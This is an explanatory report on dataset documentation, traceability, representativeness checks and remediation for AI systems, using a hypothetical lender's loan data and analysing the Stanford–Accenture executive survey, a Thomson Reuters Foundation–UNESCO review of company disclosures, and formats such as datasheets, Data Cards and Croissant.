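# Dataset documentation, traceability and remediation: how they are done and what organisations report

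## What the four practices are and what they are for

Dataset documentation, traceability, representativeness checks and remediation are four practices for managing the data used in artificial intelligence (AI) systems. An organisation that follows them writes down what its datasets contain, tracks where the data came from and which systems use it, compares the data with the people those systems will affect, and acts when a dataset turns out to be flawed.

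These practices are needed because developers build most current AI from examples rather than by writing out rules for a program to follow. They train a model by fitting it to a large set of examples, and its behaviour depends heavily on what those examples were. Faults in the examples tend to reappear in the model. By the time they do, the people who gathered the data may have left, and the dataset may have passed through several teams or companies.

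A hypothetical lender holds 10,000 past loan applications from people in three groups, A, B and C, which could be age bands, regions or ethnic groups. It trains a credit model on these applications to predict who will repay, and its staff use the model to approve or refuse new applicants.

### The four practices

Dataset documentation is a written record of why a dataset exists, what it contains, how it was collected and processed, what it should be used for, and its known faults. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) proposes a record that makes a dataset's creators think through their own assumptions as they fill it in, and that helps other people decide whether to use the dataset. The lender's record would explain how applicants were assigned to groups A, B and C, what counts as repayment, and whether the file includes people whom the lender refused. The last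 entry matters because refused applicants have no repayment history, and an analyst who joins the firm later could easily miss that gap.

Traceability is the ability to follow data forward from a source to every model that used it, and back from a model to its sources. It depends on records of provenance and lineage, which people often confuse. Provenance covers where the data came from, who produced it, and under what licence or consent. Lineage is the sequence of copies, merges and changes made after the data was collected. Suppose the lender bought some of its applications from a broker and merged them with its own. The purchase and its terms are part of the data's provenance, and the merge is part of its lineage. If the broker had no right to sell the records, the problem affects every copy of them, but if the merge scrambled the income column, the lender can still use the files from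 before the merge.

The field uses these terms more loosely. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) groups origin and lineage together as "provenance". The *Traceability* entry in the glossary of ForHumanity, an organisation that works on AI auditing, defines the term as tracing data back to its origin through a chain of custody, which covers only the backward direction. A lender that discovers a bad source has more use for the forward direction, because it needs to know which models to stop using. Good documentation does not automatically provide traceability. Gebru and colleagues say they did not intend datasheets for tracking provenance or versions, though they want each updated dataset to come with an updated datasheet.

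A representativeness check compares a dataset with a reference population, meaning the people or cases the system will be used on. For the lender, these are future applicants, who may differ from past ones, especially if the lender is about to open in a new region. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, found no single precise meaning for the word "representative". Depending on the speaker, a representative sample is typical, proportionate, inclusive or just accurate.

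*Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) shows that two of these senses conflict when someone builds an AI system. A dataset can be a miniature, in which each group has the same share as in the population, or it can offer coverage, in which every relevant part of the population appears, whatever its share. If group C is a small minority of the lender's applicants, a miniature holds few C applications, perhaps too few for the model to learn much from. Adding more improves coverage, but group C's share of the dataset then no longer matches its share of applicants. Survey statisticians can get some of both. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a US health survey that deliberately over-sampled Black people, Hispanic people and young adults, then weighted the data to match the civilian population.

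Either sense of "representative" can be right, but the checker has to say which one they mean. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found a datasheet from a leading machine learning conference in 2021 that described a sample of Wikipedia passages as representative of all possible time-sensitive information. Nobody could test that claim because it didn't specify a population or a way to measure how well the sample matched it.

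Remediation means correcting, supplementing, restricting or withdrawing a dataset with a known fault, and dealing with models already trained on it. Deprecation is the announced withdrawal of a dataset from further use. Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, recommend writing a maintenance plan before anything goes wrong. The plan should set out how the organisation will notice stale data, how it will fix errors, and how people can challenge an entry. Money is a common obstacle because funders pay more readily for new datasets than for the upkeep of old ones. The paper advises against creating a dataset if its creators can neither pay for upkeep nor accept the risk of going without it.

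### The order of work

The lender first records what it knows about the 10,000 applications. It links that record to the data's sources and to the models so that it can see what a fault would affect. It then checks for faults and remediates the ones it finds.

Each step depends on the ones before it. Hutchinson and colleagues have the future users of a dataset write down their requirements first, so that a tester can later check whether the data meets them. If the lender never recorded whom the model was for, the tester has no reference population. Remediation likewise depends on traceability. If an analyst finds that many of group C's repayment records are wrong and corrects the file, the correction does not change a model already in service or the copy that the marketing department took earlier.

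Hutchinson and colleagues describe dataset development as a cycle, in which people go back to collect more data or rewrite the requirements in response to test results. They also advise assuming that a dataset is flawed until checks show otherwise, and doing those checks before training. Holland and colleagues observed that people often scrutinise models only once they are in use. A developer who finds a bias at that point has to go back to the data, at a cost, and the model may already have harmed someone.

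### Fairness and accountability

Organisations adopt these practices for various reasons, legal compliance and plain quality control among them. Two goals carry most of the public argument.

A fairness gap is a difference between groups in a system's error rate or in the decisions it produces. The lender's model has a gap in errors if it wrongly refuses reliable payers from group C more often than reliable payers from group A. It has a gap in decisions if it approves a smaller share of C than of A, whether or not the individual refusals are mistakes. A system can have one gap without the other. The researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found a well-known gap in errors when they tested three commercial programs that classify people's gender from photographs. As Gebru and colleagues recount, the programs were close to perfect on lighter-skinned men but misclassified up to about a third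 of darker-skinned women.

In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) use "bias" only for discrimination that is both systematic and unfair, so a gap alone does not count as bias. They separate three origins of bias. Pre-existing bias comes from society's institutions and attitudes. Technical bias comes from seemingly neutral design decisions, such as the order in which a program processes its data. Emergent bias appears when people use a system outside the setting its makers had in mind, for instance on a different population.

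A representativeness check works well for catching emergent bias early, such as when a lender is about to use a model built on groups A and B to judge group C. It can do little alone against pre-existing bias. If loan officers used to be quicker to declare group C's borrowers in default, even a perfectly proportionate sample of their records will contain that bias. Hutchinson and colleagues point to research on predictive policing in the United States, where the underlying data reflected racially discriminatory and corrupt police work. A larger or better-balanced sample of those records would still have reflected how the police behaved rather than what crime occurred.

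Accountability means that a named party must explain a system's behaviour to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Hutchinson and colleagues divide it into three phases: someone supplies information, a forum discusses it and asks for more, and the forum imposes consequences. For the lender, the forum might be a financial regulator or a court. Their proposals serve the first phase, which they call necessary but not sufficient. A lender with perfect records is still unaccountable if nobody can demand to see them or if a bad answer has no consequences.

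Documentation can take away some excuses. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described several barriers to accountability for computer systems, and Hutchinson and colleagues apply them to data. One is the problem of many hands. When a broker supplies data, a contractor labels it and an engineering team trains on it, each can blame the others. Hutchinson and colleagues propose splitting the work into stages and naming an owner for each stage's document. Another barrier is the use of the computer as a scapegoat, or here, the data. Saying "the data led to the refusal" leaves out who chose the data and why.

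A lender can also meet one of the two goals without the other. It might answer fully for a model that treats group C badly, pay its fine and keep using the model. Or it might run a model with no measurable gap but have no employee who could explain it.

### Where the practices come from

Makers of electronic components supply a datasheet with each part, listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A capacitor's small departure from the ideal may be harmless in one circuit and serious in another, so buyers need this information to judge whether the part suits their circuit. Gebru and colleagues adapted the idea, and its name, for datasets.

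Large social science surveys similarly came with codebooks that documented the question wording, the sampling and the coding of answers, so that others could use the data without consulting the people who produced it. According to the DDI Alliance's *History of DDI*, a committee met in Quebec City in 1995 and drafted a common list of elements for these codebooks. The list grew into the Data Documentation Initiative, a standard for describing social science data, whose first official version came out in 2000.

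Statisticians argued over representative samples a century before machine learning researchers did. Chasalow and Levy report that when the statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer proposed representative sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895, some thought the idea dangerous, and one critic held that calculation could not replace "the real observation of facts". By the 1920s statisticians had largely accepted sampling and were arguing about how to do it.

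Machine learning researchers took up dataset documentation in earnest in 2018. The datasheets proposal was circulating by May, when Holland and colleagues discussed it alongside their own Dataset Nutrition Label, a standardised summary modelled on the nutrition labels on food. In December, Bender and Friedman published data statements, a format for documenting collections of speech and text. They drew on psychology and medicine, which require researchers to describe the people they studied. In an anonymous online survey by Holland and colleagues, 47% of respondents said they did some analysis of their data before developing a model, and 74% said their organisations had no explicit best practices for such analysis.

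Public bodies then issued their own guidance. On 8 April 2019, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, an independent group set up by the European Commission, published its non-binding *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, according to the legal researcher Ronan Ó Fathaigh. A self-assessment checklist for developers followed in July 2020, after a pilot with more than 350 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) adapted the guidelines' seven principles, which include data governance, transparency and accountability, for the Stanford and Accenture survey of large companies.

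### Three kinds of evidence

Claims that an organisation follows these practices rest on what it says privately in a survey, what it publishes, or what an outsider can verify. These sources differ mainly in who could catch a false statement.

Survey answers are the hardest to check. Senior executives answered the Stanford and Accenture survey anonymously, and *Responsible AI*, a chapter of Stanford University's annual AI Index report (Reuel, 2024), describes the companies' answers as self-reported. Anonymity makes it easier for executives to admit that nothing is in place, but it prevents anyone from comparing a particular company's answer with its files. An executive may also sincerely report a process that the engineers skip.

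When a dataset's maker publishes a statement about it under its own name, a customer, a journalist or a former employee can contradict it. But the statement is still the maker's own account, and Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet does not verify or prove what a dataset contains. Makers also choose what to leave out. Reuel's chapter reports that the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers of large AI models on openness, showed a particular lack of disclosure about training data.

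An outsider can verify some things without the maker's help. Buolamwini and Gebru measured error rates by running photographs through the three programs. Reuel describes researchers who got ChatGPT to reproduce pieces of its training data, including personal information, without knowing beforehand what the data was. This evidence is strong but narrow. An error rate shows that a gap exists but not what caused it, and a few recovered passages don't show everything the training data contains. If the lender finds that group C's repayment records are wrong, no test of its model will show whether the lender warned every team that held a copy. To check that, an auditor needs the lender's logs and the authority to demand them.

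## What organisations say they do

In February and March 2024, researchers from Stanford University and the consulting company Accenture asked large companies whether they document and trace their datasets, check them for representativeness and plan for faulty ones. Among firms that considered data risks relevant, a little under half gave the top answer for each practice, but almost none gave it for all of them. Companies' published documents show less. *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, reviewed such documents from 2,972 companies and found no evidence of a policy for checking the quality of training data at 76% of one large subset.

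### Who answered the Stanford and Accenture survey

A contractor, McGuire Research, recruited respondents through LinkedIn, partnerships and other channels, and offered them incentives. The survey received more than 15,897 responses from 22 countries, according to Reuel's AI Index chapter. Screening questions cut these to about 1,000 organisations.

The questionnaire ended early for anyone whose company earned less than $500 million a year or planned to use no AI over the next two years. It also ended early for people with no insight into their company's decisions on "responsible AI", the industry's label for managing AI's risks to people and the business. Companies that named no AI risk and expected no AI regulation were excluded too. The remaining sample was of big companies that already had some reason to worry about AI, so the results can't be extended to small firms and may make large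 ones look better than they are.

Reuel and colleagues describe the respondents as C-suite executives, but the questionnaire was also open to board members and senior engineering managers who report to an executive. People could qualify even if they learned of their company's strategy only after others had decided it.

Accenture paid for the collaboration, helped collect the data and employed four of the paper's seven authors. It sells advice on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in companies believing they still have work to do. The researchers did publish the questionnaire and the scoring rules, so readers can check how they reached their numbers.

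### The six measures

Respondents first picked the risks relevant to their AI systems. The 51% who picked privacy and data governance then rated their organisation on six measures for data quality, choosing one of five answers for each:

- **Not applied.**
- **Assess:** the firm is considering the measure but has not used it.
- **Ad hoc:** the firm has used it case by case.
- **Rolling out:** the firm has defined requirements and is extending them to all relevant AI systems.
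- **Fully operationalized:** the firm requires the measure for all relevant AI systems.

The top answer describes a requirement, so a firm can give it truthfully without checking that its teams comply. The firm also decides which systems are relevant.

Reuel and colleagues give the results for each measure in an appendix:

| Measure | Fully operationalized | Rolling out | Not applied |
|---|---|---|---|
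| Process for dataset documentation and traceability throughout the AI lifecycle | 46.8% | 31.9% | 0.2% |
| Checks that data complies with the law and, where applicable, with consent | 45.4% | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| Regular audits and updates to keep data relevant | 43.4% | 35.8% | 1.2% |
| Checks that data is representative of the demographic setting in which the system is used | 46.4% | 32.3% | 0.6% |
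| Remediation plans for, and documentation of, datasets with shortcomings | 43.7% | 31.7% | 0.6% |
| Assessment of completeness, uniqueness, consistency and accuracy | 49.7% | 35.6% | 0.2% |

About 510 firms answered, so sampling error alone could shift each figure by roughly four points either way. The shares of firms giving the top answer differ by at most six points, which is too little to rank the practices or to conclude that firms neglect remediation more than documentation.

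These figures also don't cover all 1,000 firms, because the researchers didn't ask 49% of them whether they had a documentation and traceability process. Of the firms asked, 46.8% reported having one, which is about 24% of the whole sample. The true share could be anywhere from 24%, if none of the remaining firms had a process, to 73%, if all of them did.

The wording also combines separate practices. A firm has to give a single answer for "documentation and traceability", even if it does only one of them, and the remediation measure covers both having a plan and recording the faults. Readers therefore cannot tell from these answers how many firms document datasets but cannot trace them.

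### How many measures each firm had

According to Reuel's chapter, the average company had fully operationalized 2.2 of the six measures. About 90% had fully operationalized at least one, and fewer than 0.6% had all six, which is at most three of the roughly 510 firms that answered.

Industry averages ranged from 1.96 measures in aerospace, automotive and transport to 2.52 in communications, media and technology. Latin American firms had the highest regional average, at 2.51, which is odd because Reuel and colleagues found that Latin America also had the largest share of companies with no operationalized measures for any of the risks in the survey. Not all of the regional and industry differences are statistically significant.

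The chapter and the paper also give different averages for the number of measures per firm. For data measures, the six rates in the paper's table add up to 2.75, but the chapter gives 2.2. If the chapter's figure is right, the average rate for a data measure was about 37%, compared with 46% in the paper. For reliability measures, the chapter's figure is higher, at 2.16 out of six, while the paper's rates add up to 1.89. The two match for transparency measures, at 1.43 out of four. No single correction would reconcile all these figures.

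### What chance alone would produce

Documentation, traceability and remediation depend on one another, so firms that really have one should tend to have the others. A simple calculation tests whether firms' answers follow this pattern.

The survey found that about three of the 510 firms had operationalized all six measures and about 51 had operationalized none. If every firm had the same chance of operationalizing each measure, 2.2 in 6 or about 37%, and having one measure made no other more or less likely, about one firm would have all six, or 0.24% ((2.2/6)⁶), and 33 would have none, or 6.5% ((3.8/6)⁶).

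Finding three companies where one was expected could easily be luck, but finding 51 where 33 were expected probably isn't. A group of firms seems to do little of anything. Beyond that, the clustering is weak. In every region, between 60% and 85% of firms reported one, two or three measures, and the model that treats the measures as independent predicts 80%. If every company took either all six measures or none, an average of 2.2 would mean that 37% took all six and 63% took none.

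One explanation is that companies adopt these measures as separate projects under separate managers. Another is that executives chose inconsistently between "rolling out" and "fully operationalized" from one survey item to the next. The survey data aren't enough to determine which is right. Either way, the 43.7% for remediation is a poor guide to how many firms could find every model trained on a bad dataset, since that also requires working traceability.

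The calculation's assumptions are partly false. Measures differ in popularity, but unequal rates with the same average would only lower both predicted shares. Firms also differ in how much effort they make, which raises both shares and is the clustering the test is meant to detect. The researchers' quality control could also have distorted the extremes. They screened out low-quality responses partly by looking for uniform answers, so they could have excluded companies that truthfully gave the top answer on every line.

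The result also depends on which average is correct. With the paper's rates, the independent model predicts about five firms with all six measures and 13 with none. The group with none then stands out more, and there is no sign that more firms have all six than the model predicts.

### The same pattern for other risks

Firms had fully operationalized about the same share of measures for data governance as for the other areas. According to Reuel's chapter, firms that named fairness as a risk had fully operationalized an average of 1.97 of five fairness measures (39%), and firms that named transparency had fully operationalized 1.43 of four (36%). The share was 37% for data governance, 36% for reliability and 39% for security.

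Five such different kinds of work are unlikely to have all advanced equally far. Reuel and colleagues report that 41% of firms worried about security had fully operationalized a measure covering basic security practices such as multi-factor authentication, access control and staff training. Taken literally, the responses would mean that large companies are less likely to require basic security on their AI systems than to require documentation of every dataset throughout its life. It seems more likely that respondents felt "about halfway there" overall and answered most items accordingly.

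Among firms that named accountability as a risk, only 13% said they had fully operationalized a way for affected people to seek redress, the lowest figure in that group of measures. This suggests that respondents were willing to admit gaps they saw.

One fairness measure and one transparency measure overlap with the data measures. The fairness measure is collecting representative data based on the expected users. Only 29% of organisations saw fairness as a relevant risk (20% in North America), so most of the sample never answered that question. The transparency measure is documenting how a system was developed, including its data sources, design choices and limitations. It scored 33%, well below the 46.8% for dataset documentation. Different firms answered the two questions, but the gap suggests that the percentage depends a good deal on how demanding the wording is.

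### Whether policy runs ahead of practice

Reuel and colleagues also scored every firm on two scales from 0 to 100. Organisational maturity covers policies, governance roles, training and support from leaders. Operational maturity covers the specific measures a firm applies to its AI systems, including the six for data. About 9% of firms reached the top level on the organisational scale and 0.8% on the operational one, and no firm reached the top on both. On the organisational scale, 72% of firms reached one of the top two levels, compared with 7% on the operational scale.

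The paper describes this as a gap between planning and execution, and warns that companies may look better prepared than they are. But part of the gap comes from the scoring. The organisational scale gives a company 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points for each item, depending on its progress, while the operational scale gives 100 points for a fully operationalized measure and none for anything less. A company still rolling out every measure in the survey would therefore score zero on the operational scale.

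Giving the six data measures the same partial credit as the organisational score (75 points for "rolling out", 50 for "ad hoc" and 25 for "assess") produces an average of about 79, based on the percentages in the paper's appendix. The average organisational score was about 70. When both are scored the same way, the answers do not show data governance practice lagging behind policy.

There is still a good argument for strict marking, because a representativeness check that a company has not yet extended to its credit model doesn't help the people that model turns down. But strict marking would have to apply to policies as well. Only 23% of firms chose the top answer for how they identify AI risks, about half the rate for the data measures.

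Reuel and colleagues report that greater exposure to AI regulation goes with lower maturity on both scales, and suggest that regulation complicates the work. But the answers in their questionnaire run from firms already under regulation, through firms expecting it within three or five years, to firms expecting none, so low numbers mean more exposure. Unless the researchers reversed the numbering before their analysis, their negative coefficient means that firms already under regulation reported higher maturity, which is the opposite of what the paper says.

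### Why the answers may run high

Self-report bias is the tendency of people to describe themselves, or their employers, more favourably than an observer would. It can happen without lying. For example, an executive who approved a documentation policy will remember the policy more vividly than they remember the teams that ignored it. The researchers tried to reduce the problem with anonymity, indirect questions and reverse-coded items, in which agreeing gives the less flattering answer. They still list social desirability (the wish to give a respectable answer) among the survey's weaknesses.

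The "not applied" column in the table gives some reason for suspicion. About one firm in 500 said it had no process at all for documenting and tracing datasets, whereas most respondents to Holland and colleagues' survey six years earlier had reported no explicit best practices for analysing data. Practice surely improved in between, but the two surveys also had different respondents, since the 2024 researchers wanted senior staff who had a view of strategy.

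Selection also tends to make reported practices look better than they are. People whose companies have something to report are probably more willing to answer a voluntary 25-minute survey on responsible AI. Firms that had not noticed their data risks skipped the data questions, and these firms may well have the weakest practices.

Some questions, including the one on data measures, had no "not applicable" option, although the sample included companies that only use AI systems made by others. A retailer that rents a customer-service chatbot, for example, may hold no training data, so no answer on the scale would be accurate. It would look negligent if it answered "not applied", but diligent if it answered "fully operationalized" with its customer database in mind, even though nobody at the company knows what data the chatbot was trained on. The very low "not applied" figures suggest that few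 companies in this position chose that answer.

Many respondents may also have thought that the training data of bought systems was someone else's responsibility. Some 88% agreed that companies developing foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products, are responsible for mitigating all the associated risks. An executive who believes that could honestly answer without counting the largest datasets behind the company's AI.

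The survey also dates from early 2024, so its rate is weak evidence about firms that have adopted AI since then. McKinsey research cited by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that the share of companies using AI in at least one business function rose from 78% to 88% in 2025.

### What companies publish

The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO gathered annual reports, sustainability reports, privacy policies and web pages from large companies in 11 sectors. They used a large language model to search the documents and fill in a questionnaire for each company. The model could enter an answer only where a document contained explicit evidence. If the evidence was ambiguous or needed interpretation, the answer was recorded as "insufficient information". Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample.

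The researchers invited companies to correct and add to their entries, but the report acknowledges only 14 for actively sharing their practices. For nearly all the others, the dataset records what the company chose to publish.

The sample is large but not random. The team gave more weight to sectors where AI seemed more likely to affect workers and human rights, then favoured companies with high market values and many employees. Investors could also nominate companies. The team left out a few firms because it found too little information about them, which slightly raises the apparent level of disclosure.

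The report's headline figure on data is that 76% of "these companies" show no evidence of policies to evaluate the quality of data used to train AI systems. "These companies" most likely means the 43.7% that publicly communicate an AI strategy. If so, roughly 310 of about 1,300 companies with a strategy show evidence of a policy, or about one in ten of the full 2,972. If the 76% applied to the whole sample, about 710 companies would show such evidence. Quoting the figure as "76% of companies" could therefore make the number that disclose a policy look more than twice as large as it is.

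The neighbouring figures support the narrower reading. The report says one in five companies with AI strategies has policies for sharing data with outside AI providers, but it gives regional rates of about 18% in Australasia and the United Kingdom and 12% or less everywhere else. Since no region reaches 20%, the regional rates must be based on a larger group, presumably all companies.

Other numbers in the report need the same caution. The share of companies that publicly follow an AI governance framework is 13% in most of the report but 28.7% in one place. The share that let users request deletion of their data and stop AI systems from processing it is 16% in the text but 18% in a graphic. Disclosure is low whichever figures are used, but differences of a few points between sectors may not be reliable.

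Honouring a deletion request depends on traceability, because the company has to know which datasets hold the person's records and which systems use them. A company could promise deletion without being able to carry it out, so the 16% figure may overstate how many companies can delete the data.

The report found that 72% of companies "do not report conducting any impact assessment" on AI. Thomson Reuters, summarising the study on its website, wrote that 72% of companies "conduct no AI impact assessments". The researchers had no way of knowing this, because a company may conduct assessments without reporting them.

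### How a private answer and a public record can both be true

The survey and the document review touch on three similar subjects. In each case, companies claim about twice as much in private as they show in public:

| Subject | Executives' private answers, 2024 | Evidence in public documents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 79% said the chief executive or board takes full responsibility for responsible AI | 40% report board or committee oversight of AI |
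| Training | 74% said responsible AI is part of all AI-related staff training | 31% claim to have an AI training programme |
| Data quality | 50% had fully operationalized data quality assessment | 24% show a policy for evaluating training data |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The survey left out firms without AI plans, but the document review included them. The data row compares firms that worried about data risks with firms that probably had a public AI strategy. Part of the gap between the columns therefore comes from differences in which companies were counted. But the gap for data quality is no wider than the gap for staff training, which companies have good reason to publicise. That counts against the idea that executives exaggerated about data in particular.

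Both columns could accurately describe the same firm. The hypothetical lender, for example, might have an internal rule that every credit model needs a completed dataset record, so its risk officer would correctly answer "fully operationalized" in the survey. If the lender says in its annual report only that it uses data responsibly, a language model given that sentence would correctly enter "insufficient information", because the sentence contains no explicit policy on training data. Neither answer shows whether anyone filled in the record for group C's applications.

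A company may have ordinary reasons not to publish such a rule. Investors seldom ask about dataset records, and a detailed account could help competitors. Customers and regulators can also hold the company to a published promise. Board committees, in contrast, are already a regular part of annual reports. This may be why the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found board or committee oversight at 40% of companies but a policy for human oversight of AI systems at only 12%. Their report concludes that companies describe governance in concept more often than they demonstrate it in operation. However, the figures could also arise because companies find committees easier to write about.

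Even fuller disclosures tend to cover only policy. The report presents the telecommunications company Vodafone as a case study in handling data. Vodafone describes a governance board, an office for responsible AI, a rule that AI systems may use customer data only on a clear legal basis, and safeguards such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. These commitments are specific enough that a customer could complain if Vodafone broke them. But the case study doesn't include the number of datasets that feed Vodafone's AI systems, or the number with complete records.

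## How to document a dataset

Documenting a dataset takes six steps: name an owner for the record, choose a format, answer its questions while collecting the data, list the known faults, have someone else review the answers, and update them with each new version of the dataset. Many datasets have no record. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) found that in March 2023 only 31% of the datasets on Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing models and data, had any text in their documentation file. Most records that do exist describe a dataset's contents much better than its faults.

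### Naming an owner

One person rarely knows enough to fill in a whole record. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues asked 14 practitioners at one large technology company to answer the datasheet questions for a dataset they had worked with. Those who trained models often couldn't say how the company had obtained the data, and those who worked closer to data collection struggled with the questions on cleaning and labelling. Only one participant asked a colleague to confirm an answer.

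The owner's main job is therefore to get each answer from whoever knows it. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) presents a format developed at Google and recommends assigning each field to the most suitable person. At the hypothetical lender, the purchasing manager knows the terms of the broker's sale, the loan officers know why they refused people, and an engineer knows how the two files were merged.

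Assigning ownership to a role rather than a person also helps. Chang and Custis (2022) interviewed 24 practitioners for *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation* and found that the people who understood a dataset or model had often changed teams or left, especially at larger companies.

### Choosing a format

Five formats come up most often, and they suit different jobs:

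| Format | What it is | Most useful for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Written answers to about 50 questions, from a dataset's purpose to its maintenance | Making creators think through a new dataset, especially one about people | Slow to write and hard for software to read |
| Data statement | A description of a language dataset, including who the speakers are and which variety of the language they use | Judging whether results will hold for other speakers | Covers only speech and text |
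| Dataset Nutrition Label | A short standard summary, with alerts about licences and possible harms | Comparing datasets before choosing one | Leaves little room for explanation |
| Data Card | A structured summary whose rows grow more detailed from left to right | Companies with many datasets and readers of varying expertise | Readers still need access to technical help |
| Croissant, with its responsible AI extension | A structured file that programs can read | Publishing, finding and loading datasets | Software can't judge most of the responsible AI entries |

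A datasheet best suits the lender, which has one important file about people and needs its staff to think about how they made it. If the lender later trained a model on recorded customer calls, it should add a data statement, because a model trained mostly on one dialect may misinterpret customers who speak another. Data Cards are more useful to a company with hundreds of datasets, because they make records comparable. Over two years, Pushkarna and colleagues created 22 Data Cards with 12 teams and condensed the recurring questions into a template with 31 themes.

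Most organisations shorten whatever format they choose. Nine of the 24 people whom Chang and Custis interviewed adapted public templates to their needs. Gebru and colleagues expect this, but their experience suggests that the legal and ethical questions would be cut first. When the researchers tested an early datasheet, product teams tended to avoid these questions, which were in a separate section. The researchers then broke up that section and spread its questions across the stages of the work. A team that trims a datasheet should keep the questions about errors, missing data and unsuitable uses, because those answers are the hardest for a later user to work out from the file.

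### What software can check in a Croissant file

Croissant is a standard for metadata, or structured information about a dataset. It builds on Schema.org, a vocabulary search engines use to index web content, so people can find a dataset wherever its makers publish it. They can also load it directly into common machine learning tools. Jain, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) added 20 fields to Croissant, on topics such as collection, labelling, bias and maintenance, in *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI*.

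Three large dataset platforms, Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML, now support Croissant. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) reports that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required a Croissant file with the responsible AI fields for every dataset submitted in 2026. In a survey after the 2025 conference, 16% of authors in its datasets track reported trouble with their submissions, mainly in hosting the data and generating the Croissant file.

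The lender's file might include these four fields:

| Field | The lender's entry | What software can check | What a person has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rai:dataCollectionTimeframe` | 2019-01-01 to 2023-12-31 | Both dates are valid and in the right order | Whether the broker's records cover the same years |
| `rai:dataCollectionType` | Self-reporting | The entry is on the list of recommended values | Whether anyone verified applicants' stated income |
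| `rai:dataCollectionMissingData` | Repayment is blank for refused applicants | The field contains text | Whether other columns have gaps too |
| `rai:dataReleaseMaintenancePlan` | The credit data team updates the file every quarter | The field contains text | Whether the team does so |

In the 2024 version, 19 of the 20 responsible AI fields take plain text, including the number of labels per item. The exception is the collection timeframe, which takes a date. A program can detect an empty text field, but it can't easily detect a wrong answer.

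One of the sample records that Jain and colleagues published seems to contain such an error. The record describes the BigScience ROOTS corpus, a large body of text used to train a language model, but its entry for biases mentions safety ratings "for each conversation", which ROOTS doesn't have. The entry appears to belong to DICES-350, a set of rated chatbot conversations that the paper also uses as an example. A format check would accept the entry because it is valid text in a valid field, but anyone who knew the corpus would notice the mistake.

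Even simple fields can be ambiguous. When Arda and colleagues had people check entries for a dataset's publisher, the checkers agreed no more often than they would have by chance. Some took the publisher to be the website hosting the data, some the conference, and some the authors' institution.

### Answering the questions

Gebru and colleagues advise reading every question before collecting any data, then answering each group of questions at the matching stage of the work. Reading ahead lets a team change its plans. If the lender's staff see a question about missing information before they start, they can ask loan officers to note the reason for each refusal while they still remember it.

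Some of the people Chang and Custis interviewed kept rough notes as they worked and tidied them up at the end of each stage. This is probably the easiest way to get accurate answers, because the team doesn't have to reconstruct its decisions.

The datasheet question "Is any information missing from individual instances?" also calls for a description and a reason. The lender could give this vague answer:

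> Yes, some repayment data is missing.

Or it could give a usable one:

> Repayment is blank for 2,350 of the 10,000 applications because we refused them, so there was no loan to repay. This affects 20% of group A (1,200 of 6,000), 25% of group B (750 of 3,000) and 40% of group C (400 of 1,000). A blank does not mean a default. This file alone is not suitable for predicting how refused applicants would have repaid. We have not checked whether income is also missing more often for group C. The credit data team made these counts on version 3.

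Both answers are true, but with the vague one an analyst has to guess what a blank means. Suppose 10% of accepted borrowers defaulted in both group A and group C. An analyst who counts blanks as defaults will get a default rate of 28% for A and 46% for C. A model trained on the resulting data will treat C as much riskier, even though accepted borrowers in the two groups repaid equally often.

Deleting the blank rows avoids that mistake but leaves only 600 records from group C, all for people the loan officers chose to approve. The usable answer includes a warning about this too, along with which version was counted and who counted it, so a reviewer can repeat the counts.

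In the sentence about income, the lender admits that it doesn't know something. Participants in the studies by Pushkarna and colleagues considered such "known unknowns" as important as known facts when deciding whether to use a dataset. They wanted to know whether an answer was missing because nobody knew it or because the company was keeping it secret, which a blank field doesn't show.

### Review and updates

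The reviewer should be someone who has not worked on the dataset. Many practitioners in the study by Heger and colleagues left terms, contents and tools unexplained, and people who already know those terms are unlikely to notice. A good test is for the reviewer to plan a use of the data from the record alone and list every question they would need to ask the owner. The reviewer should also recount a few of the figures, because even clear answers in the record can be wrong.

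Each new version of a dataset needs updated documentation that notes what changed and how the owner told existing users. This is harder for data that arrives continuously. In one study, ten of the 14 practitioners chose to document such a dataset, and they struggled with questions as basic as how many records it held. For fast-changing data, Gebru and colleagues suggest giving a rate, such as records per second, instead of a total.

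A dataset's record should link to the code for the processing steps and explain in words what the code leaves out. Several practitioners told Heger and colleagues that the code that produces a dataset is its best documentation, since a separate document goes out of date. Code does record the processing steps exactly. But someone reading the lender's code would learn only that the repayment column has blanks, not that the blanks are refused applicants or that they shouldn't be treated as defaults.

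### What audits of real records find

Yang and colleagues examined all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. The platform asks for a "dataset card", a page with five suggested sections. About 42% of datasets had no card and another 27% had an empty one. The remaining 31% had some documentation and accounted for 95% of downloads.

Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% had text in all five sections of the card, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. Well-funded teams may produce both better data and better cards, so this difference doesn't show that good documentation attracts users. A section also counted as complete if it had a matching title and any text beneath it, even a single unhelpful sentence.

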